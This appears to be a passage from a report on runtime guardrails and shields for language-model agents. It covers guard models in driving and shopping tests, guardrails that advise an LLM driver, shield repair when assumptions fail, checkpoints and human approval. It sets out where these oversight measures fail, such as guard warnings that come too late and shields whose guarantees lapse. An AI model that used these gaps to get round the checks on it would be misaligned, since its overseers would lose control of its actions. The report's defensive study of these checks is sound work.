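Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of LlamaGuard, a guard model that detects danger but offers no alternative action. It had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, but the car reached its goal no more often than it did without the guard. Adding a controller that could steer the car to safety hardly helped. The guard had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so its warnings often came too late for any steering to prevent one.

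The shopping test set a budget of $50 and let the agent remove up to five items before checkout. In one case, the cart held seven items costing $469.89 in total. An unguarded agent removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, but the agent then had four items and only two removals left. The two cheapest items cost $50.99 together, so it could no longer meet the budget. The guardrail kept the total within budget in this case and in seven of the eight carts overall. GPT-4o also scored seven, and Llama 3.1 8B scored five. Eight carts are too few to separate these results with confidence.

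In the third test, the guardrail advised a driver simulated by another language model. When the guardrail gave advice only after detecting danger, the share of successful trips rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. For a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. The researchers put the correct steering action in the guardrail's prompt, so the test measures how well the guardrail persuades the driver, not whether it can work out where to steer.

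None of the trained guardrails has a proof. In theory, a guardrail with exact estimates would intervene only when necessary and prevent every avoidable failure, but the trained one overestimated its ability to recover. In the driving tests, it recognised only 56 per cent of the actions after which it could not prevent a failure. The method also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which many office tasks lack.

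### Checking that the assumptions still hold

Software can check during the run whether the environment still matches its model, but this preserves the guarantee only if a safe action is still available when the software detects a mismatch. In the earlier wet-road example, the car starts to brake from 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, and slows by 4 m/s each second instead of the 5 that the model predicts. After one second, the software measures a speed of 16 m/s and detects the problem. By then the gap is 27 metres, but the car needs 32 metres to stop.

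Georgescu and colleagues try to repair the shield when an assumption fails. In one of their tests, a controller has to run a pump when the water in a mine is high and switch it off when there is methane, which could explode. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, its rules contradict each other and no action is allowed. The repair system pauses the agent, relaxes the broken assumption, and weakens the rules if no shield can then satisfy them.

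The repaired shield followed its rules in every test run, while the shield that kept both original rules always failed. However, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new rules can be satisfied from the current state, but the original guarantee no longer holds, and someone still has to decide whether the weaker one is acceptable.

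*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a system that updates the estimated probabilities in its environment model during the run and periodically computes a new shield. This reduces risk as the estimates improve, but a wrong estimate can still make an unsafe action look safe.

Bensalem and colleagues propose limiting how many steps an agent may take before a checkpoint. This can preserve a guarantee if a proof covers, say, ten steps from any state in a start set. After ten steps, the software checks whether the current state is in that set. If it is, the proof covers the next ten steps; otherwise, the agent needs a safe way to stop. Without such a proof, shorter runs only reduce risk, as when the office assistant starts a new session every ten steps.

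Asking a person preserves a guarantee if the agent can wait safely and the environment model covers every possible response, including no response. In the transfer example, the assistant should therefore ask before the debit. Software can then guarantee that no transfer happens without approval, but the person may still approve a wrong transfer, so approval only reduces the risk of wrong transfers.

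A proof under the unconstrained-agent assumption remains valid when the operator replaces the language model, but a changed tool may no longer satisfy its contract. If the company runs the tool itself, software can block any version that engineers haven't verified, which preserves the guarantee. An outside service can change without notice, and regular test calls make it more likely, but not certain, that someone will detect the change. A learned guardrail needs new tests after either kind of update. Pandya and colleagues' driving guardrail improved the success rate of all three language models they tried it with, but it may not work with a fourth.
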